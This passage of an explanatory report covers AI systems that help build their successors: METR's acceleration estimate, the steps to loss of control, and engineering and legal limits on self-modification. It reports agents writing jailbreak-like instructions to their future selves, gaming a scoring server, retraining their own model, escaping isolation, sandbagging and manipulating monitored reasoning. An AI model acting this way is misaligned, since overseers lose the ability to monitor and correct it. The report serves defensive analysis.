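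Using more agents wouldn't necessarily help. Choosing the best of several agents' answers to a task can't beat the answer that the best of those agents could eventually reach alone. A majority vote can do better than any one of the agents, but only if they fail on different tasks. In the same experiments, most of 30 agents from one model family failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

### When AI systems help build their successors

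A company that trains a new model isn't limited by the old one's weights, and AI systems now do much of the work of training new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

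Both figures measure activity rather than how much faster the models improve. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to describe an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not yet built one.

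Improvement could compound without such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, published well before language models could do research, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) observed that AI research is a collection of tasks, which AI can automate piece by piece. Each advance improves the tools available for the next, so the technology as a whole improves recursively even though no single agent modifies itself. Drexler called the wider picture "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each provide a service, and one of the services is developing new ones. He expected that by the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, there would be little reason to want it.

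The retailer could run a small version of this. One system would write training examples, another would train the bot and a third would grade it. None of them could change its own weights, but each month's versions would be better because of the work the previous month's versions did.

If Drexler is right, improvements can compound without the second and third steps of the chain, in which a tool can act on the system that has it and the system uses it on itself. An engineer could then lock every agent out of its own files without slowing the research. Salib's reasons why an AI might refuse to improve itself would also be much weaker, because the company decides whether to train the next model.

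Separating the work into services has safety advantages because people can inspect what passes between them. Drexler thought people could guide and monitor fast research from outside its central loop. He didn't think this made the research safe, and he warned that the same services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

Companies have since moved away from the arrangement he described, because one general model can now do many of these jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes language models filtering training data and grading other models' answers on a massive scale. It also reports that an employee of one AI company used internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models.

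If the same model writes the exercises and grades the answers, it may overlook its own mistakes, much as the 30 coding agents from one family tended to fail on the same tasks. The nominally separate services would then share a single point of failure.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most thorough outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluation group had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

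METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

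The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

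METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate has doubled and the causes add up, the rate would still be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

A new training method can also speed up AI progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers were already training reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so that method alone can't explain the new doubling, but a later method might have had a similar effect.

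Outsiders can't check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

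METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. I find the doubling believable, partly because METR disclosed so much of what it had to leave out, but accepting the 80% figure depends almost entirely on trusting METR's judgement.

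### Whether the acceleration will continue

A single doubling in the rate of improvement can't show whether gains are compounding. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in each of two years and 20 in the third. If they gain 20 again in the fourth year, the rate rose once and stayed at its new level, but if they gain 40, each gain may be helping to produce the next. METR measured the first rise in the rate, and nobody yet has a comparable measurement of a second.

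*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material, so critics can't tell which ones METR considered.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated what the doubling implies. Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Under the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times today because the company has already used up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

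The calculation depends heavily on the formula. If labour counted for two thirds of research output instead of half, the range would be about three to five times. Because of diminishing returns, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again under the square-root formula would take another fourfold increase in labour, to about 40 times what people alone could provide. Cotra thinks AI may well supply such gains as it improves, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether that happens depends on how much the next model speeds up the researchers, and the public evidence on that is inconclusive.

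Participants in the CSET workshop who had strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues had anticipated this sort of deadlock, warning that new data may not resolve the disagreement because each side has different assumptions about how AI research works.

METR's figure is consistent with both views. If AI did half of the research work in almost no time, research would go about twice as fast and stay at that speed until AI took over some of the other half. People who expect a plateau think the remaining work is of a different kind, while those who expect an explosion think AI will soon do that too. Even so, workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

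Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think the remaining work is different. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

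Their objection is a good reason not to treat METR's estimate as a measure of general research ability, since the benchmarks behind it mostly have clear answers. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". But the rejected papers are weaker evidence against compounding itself because, on Drexler's account, research can speed up a great deal before any one agent can carry out a whole project. Kapoor and colleagues also expect slow human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society, but most of that change has to happen outside the companies that build the models.

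Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on a different bottleneck, which is how confident companies are in their monitoring. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but in a September 2026 essay, "An Alien Mind", Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

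If he is right, *r* depends partly on companies' choices, because a company that stops whenever it can't monitor its models will improve them more slowly than the technology allows. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants the companies' safety policies to become mandatory. He also says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defensive systems. Kahn calls this argument circular.

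### What turns improvement into loss of control

A company could train a much better model every month and still be able to correct, limit and stop each one. Several other things would have to go wrong before it lost that ability. Some researchers do expect rapid improvement to end in loss of control very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, predicts a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

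For control to be lost, a system must first have goals that people would want to correct, or goals that drift as it changes. The drift need not involve a plan, as the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation showed. Several participants in the CSET workshop worried that systems that already have unwanted goals could use an automated research process to advance them. For example, a model that writes training data for its successor might pass those goals on.

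The change also has to persist. If the retailer's agent goes wrong, the engineer can restore last week's checkpoint, but that won't repair a successor that has already trained on the agent's work. Faster research creates more successors. Suppose engineers take 90 days to discover a flaw. If the company trains a new version every 60 days, one successor may have inherited it by then. If it trains one every 15 days, six may have, and removing the flaw could mean giving up three months of progress.

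The system also needs computing power. Small edits to its own weights take very little, but training a successor that can compete with the best models takes a vast amount, which a system acting alone would have to steal or earn without anyone noticing. A company has already granted that computing power to systems working in its research programme. A system with bad goals might therefore do more damage by doing its assigned research in a subtly harmful way than by escaping.

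Finally, people have to miss the problem or be unable to reverse it. According to Toner and colleagues, automation makes this more likely because it leaves less research output that people can read and check, and because faster progress gives them less time to do so. They also expect competition to push companies to automate as quickly as they can. A company that notices a fault but keeps going to stay ahead of its rivals hasn't yet lost control, because it could still stop, but it may wait too long.

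Compounding makes most of these conditions easier to meet, but control can be lost without it. A system already capable enough to evade correction might need only one change to its goals, or none.

Developers have to judge such risks before they know the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on claims that address many of the same risks, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats and considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. The report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

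METR reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also guessed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight because they worked only from an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

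Alongside the November estimate, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR found that the main reason to think Anthropic's models posed little risk in July was that they weren't capable enough to do much harm. That reason weakens as the models improve, and METR found that by October Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as it used to. Better safeguards could keep the risk low as capabilities grow, but Anthropic would have to show that they work, because it could no longer rely on its models being too weak to get around them.

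## Ways of limiting a system's access to itself

A company whose models keep improving needs limits that still work when the model can do harm. The retailer's engineer can choose from several, which interrupt the six-step chain at different points.

| Measure | Step it blocks | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | 1, the grant | A person has to do the job | A general tool can take its place |
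| Give read access only | 2, the tool's reach | The agent can propose repairs but not make them | The agent can still write notes that it later reads |
| Separate training from deployment | 4, persistence | Delay and a second check | Another program deploys on the agent's behalf |
| Test the changed model as a new one | 5, wider powers | Computing time and good tests | The tests miss the change |
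| Let delegated permissions only shrink | 5, wider powers | More blocked tasks | A permission reaches further than its wording |
| Keep versions and roll back | 6, loss of correction | Storage and record-keeping | The effects have already spread |

No measure in the table acts on the third step, the system's choice to use the tool on itself. The engineer can influence that choice, for instance by giving the agent an easy way to fix the application, but she can't rely on it.

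### Withholding the tool or the right to write

The engineer could run the training herself and let the agent only suggest examples. She would have to spend time on every repair, and the restriction works only if the agent has no other way to change the weights. An agent with a command line may be able to install training software, and editing weights directly needs no training job. So she also has to store the weights file under an account whose files the agent can read but not change. The agent could still run probes on the network and report what it found.

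Making an agent's weights read-only doesn't stop it from influencing its later behaviour through its notes. When a long task fills a model's input, many scaffolds have the model summarise its progress and then continue from the summary. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an OpenAI disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into these summaries. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its restrictions) in one training run for an unreleased model, and at least one false instruction changed what the model did later. Engineers can't close this route completely, because an agent has to carry information forward to finish a long task. But they can keep permissions in software that the model's text can't alter, so that nothing in a summary can grant one.

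Training a model to resist modification is a poor substitute for protecting its weights file. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, current methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples. An agent with a fine-tuning tool could supply those examples as easily as a person could.

Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. That is a reason to add other limits, since an agent that gets past one barrier may still be stopped by another.

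### Separating training from deployment

Engineers can divide the work on a model so that an agent can't both change the model and deploy it, just as accountants keep the person who orders a payment from also approving it. The agent's credential lets it start a training run, which saves its result to a new file that the agent can't alter. A second program tests that file. Changing which file the live systems load requires a separate credential that the agent doesn't hold.

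The deployment service must also check that the file it loads is the one that passed. It can compute a *hash*, a short string derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the hash in the approval. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so the agent couldn't substitute another model after the tests.

Irregular reached a similar position after its agent retrained the model it was running on. Training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering, but an agent that can do both can make lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. Irregular recommends controlling whether a task allows the agent to change the model, and how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. The agent might ignore an instruction not to change the model, so its permissions have to enforce that limit.

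Separation slows work, and a small company may not have a second person to approve changes. It also fails if the agent controls a program that can deploy, as the retailer's agent did through the build script. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues more generally that hazards can arise from interactions between components even when no component has failed. The engineer therefore has to reassess what the agent can reach after dividing the credentials, and either remove its permission to edit the build script or have someone else check each edit.

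### Testing a changed model as if it were new

Fine-tuning a model to fix how it handles refunds can also make it less likely to refuse some requests or to ask before acting, and testing only refunds would miss these changes. The engineer may have granted other permissions because the model used to ask first, so she should repeat every test that the original model had to pass before she trusted it, including the tests for tasks that only the agent does.

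Evidence from ordinary software supports this. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, built from 50 real projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Starting from their own changes lowered their success rate by 5.6 percentage points on average, with a drop in all ten combinations of coding system and model. The main cause was earlier tests that the agents had left failing, rather than code that was harder to work with. These agents were not modifying themselves, but an agent that works on its own scaffold also builds on its own earlier changes.

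A model can pass every test and still have rare faults. If it misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 300 tests without a failure, the engineer can be fairly confident only that the fault rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean about 100 bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A change that takes effect only on a certain kind of text could pass any number of tests that don't contain it.

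An agent that can keep submitting changes will eventually pass by luck. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing, 20 different useless changes have about a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. In one Anthropic experiment, limiting the number of attempts helped only when the limit was very tight. Anthropic had AI agents research how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one, removed the correct answers from their workspace, and scored their predictions on a remote server. The agents still found ways to game the score. A cap of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work suppressed this, but at any practical cap the agents spaced out their submissions and used the same tricks.

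A better precaution is to reserve some tests for a single use, as Fan and colleagues did in their weight-editing experiments, but someone then has to keep writing new tests.

### Keeping versions and rolling back

tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a blog post, suggests treating an agent's changes to itself as engineers treat changes to the structure of a database. Each change has a name and a version number, has to pass tests before it goes live, and comes with a way to reverse it. The running system always has a record of which version it is.

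Storing copies of a model's weights is practical. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 30 full copies would fill about 1.6 terabytes. Storing a small LoRA file for each change would take far less space.

The saved version has to include the whole agent, though. If the engineer restores last week's weights but keeps this week's memory, which contains the lesson that refunds earn five stars, the bot may immediately start promising refunds again. She needs to restore the weights, prompt, memory and tool code that were saved together, and she loses any good changes made since then.

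Rolling back can't undo the bot's disclosure of a customer's address or its promise of a refund. It also can't repair a successor trained on the faulty model's output, and it depends on someone noticing the fault. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to restrict agents after the summer's breakouts, while their ability to detect loss of control fell behind.

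### Letting delegated permissions only shrink

When an agent starts another agent, the new one should get no more authority than the first one had, and preferably only what its part of the job needs. Surapani and colleagues want software to check this at every tool call, because a credential shows only that an agent may do something in general. The check should also establish whose authority the agent is using and for what task. In the notation of sets, the permissions available for a call are

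*P* = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *T*

where *U* is what the person asking may do, *O* is what the company's policy allows, and *T* is what the task requires. The engineer may deploy models, but if the task is to write refund examples, *T* leaves deployment out and neither the agent nor its sub-agents can do it.

Numerical allowances, such as a limit on commands per task, need a different rule from permissions. The scaffold has to divide the first agent's allowance among its sub-agents instead of giving each the full amount.

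The drawback is that agents are refused more often, and someone must then decide whether the task needed the extra permission. The rule also can't correct an initial grant that was too broad. If the first agent can reach the deployment service through the build script, a sub-agent that inherits the right to edit the script can reach it too, even though its list of permissions is shorter.

### Two of the limits in the retailer's case

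Suppose the engineer gives the fine-tuning tool back to the agent but separates training from deployment and treats every changed model as a new model. She has also made the build script read-only for the agent.

The agent traces the false refund promises to the shared model, writes 400 training conversations and starts a training run. The tool saves the result as version 8, while the bot and the agent keep running on version 7. The third step of the chain has now partly succeeded, because the agent has used the tool on a copy of its own model, but nothing depends on that copy yet.

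A separate program then runs the tests. In a hypothetical result, the model answers 96% of refund questions correctly, up from 71%, but it checks 64% of risky commands with a person before running them, down from 98%.

She lets the bot load version 8, because the bot can't run commands, and leaves the agent on version 7. This is simpler than sending version 8 back for more training, but the bot and the agent no longer share one file, so she now has two models to maintain and test.

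If version 8 reveals customers' names, which the tests didn't cover, she can have the bot load version 7 again within minutes, but that won't undo the disclosures already made. Neither measure stops the agent from saving a misleading note in its memory, so she would have to version and test its memory separately.

### What human approval can establish

In March 2024 a group of scientists that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and published a non-binding statement proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

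The retailer's engineer would satisfy the wording by clicking "approve" on version 8. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) observes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An approver can easily judge whether a change is within scope, which systems will load it and whether anyone can reverse it, but she can't tell what effects it will have by looking at the weights. An approver of the most successful edit in Fan and colleagues' experiments would have had no better way to predict the result than to run the model.

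Human review becomes less reliable as the number of changes grows. If an agent proposes 60 changes a day and each needs 20 minutes of review, reviewing them all takes 20 hours. The reviewer will probably start reading only the summaries, which are written by the same agent that proposed the changes.

One option is for the engineer to set the evidence a change requires instead of judging the change itself. She decides in advance which tests a new version must pass, who writes them, and how many customers may use it in its first week, and she refuses any change whose tests don't exist yet. She still can't assess everything a change might do, but she has limited what it can affect before she learns more.

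*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even as AI takes over this work.
2. They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
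3. They should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated AI research.
4. They should secure their critical AI software against theft, including theft by AI systems.

The first safeguard comes closest to a standard for meaningful approval, but it is also the hardest to meet, because automation reduces how much of the work people see. The second would catch a system that tried to train a large successor in secret, but it would probably miss small direct edits, so a company also needs to log every write to a weights file. The last two matter mainly once a system has become dangerous, and they apply much more to large developers than to the retailer.

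### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies have written policies that require stronger precautions once their models can do enough AI research. They adopted these policies voluntarily and revise them often.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The High level requires stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

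The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. At the lower level, AI has substantially accelerated AI development beyond historical rates. At the higher level, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework's safety reviews cover large internal deployments of such models as well as public releases.

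The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its upper threshold at two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days earlier.

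A threshold that takes expected progress into account gives a company time to prepare, and Anthropic's announcement is an example of this. But the company itself judges when it has crossed the threshold, and it can also change the threshold.

All three policies base their thresholds on how much AI speeds up or replaces research, and none of the thresholds depends on whether a system can change itself. The agent in Irregular's experiment retrained and replaced its own model without coming near any of them. A company could therefore comply fully with its policy and still give an agent the combination of permissions that made this possible.

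### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

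The law also gives company thresholds some legal force, since California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

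The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the act's duties for the most capable models, and other companies must show this another way. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible sources.

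These rules require companies to assess and disclose risks, but none of them forbids an AI system to change itself or requires a person's approval before it does. They come closest to the 2024 red line where they cover internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to address risky internal uses as well as public releases. This matters here because a company's own research systems are the ones most likely to have training tools. A US Senate bill from September 2025, which has not become law, went further in its wording. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that alters safety constraints without authorisation.

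None of these frontier-model duties apply to the retailer, because fine-tuning an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power they specify. The retailer decides whether its agent can retrain itself.

### The case against strict limits

Safety researchers need the tools that these measures would restrict. Finding a hidden behaviour may require access to a model's activations, and removing it requires changing the weights. AI agents could speed up this work, which is what Anthropic was trying to do with its automated researchers. A rule that no agent may examine or modify a model like itself would slow safety research.

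Limits can also affect the wrong users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that reduce the model's help with some AI development without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that the methods include changing the prompt and steering the model's activations, and that it expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to doing this silently. His objection is especially good for research, because a scientist whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the safeguards had reduced the model's help. An open refusal would avoid that problem, but it would also show people which requests to disguise.

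Applying the limits to deployment rather than research removes most of this conflict. A safety team can let agents edit copies of a model, as Fan and colleagues did, on isolated machines and with no power to release the results. Some conflict remains because isolation can fail, and because research on copies is useful only if someone eventually applies the results to a live model.

The other objection is that a company that holds back its agents may fall behind a less careful one, which would then build the most powerful systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, one company's decision could loosen the limits for all of them.

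Some limits slow a company more than others. If a company trains a new version every 15 days and adds two days of testing before the next run can start, it would produce about 21 versions a year instead of 24. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with losing three months of work because a flaw spread through several versions before anyone noticed. Keeping earlier versions and denying the system permission to deploy would cause even less delay. Having people review every change would slow a company far more, and the concern about falling behind competitors is a serious objection to that limit.

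A rule binding every developer in a country would remove most of the competitive disadvantage there, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals. It would also do little about models whose weights are already public, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it and give it any tools they like.
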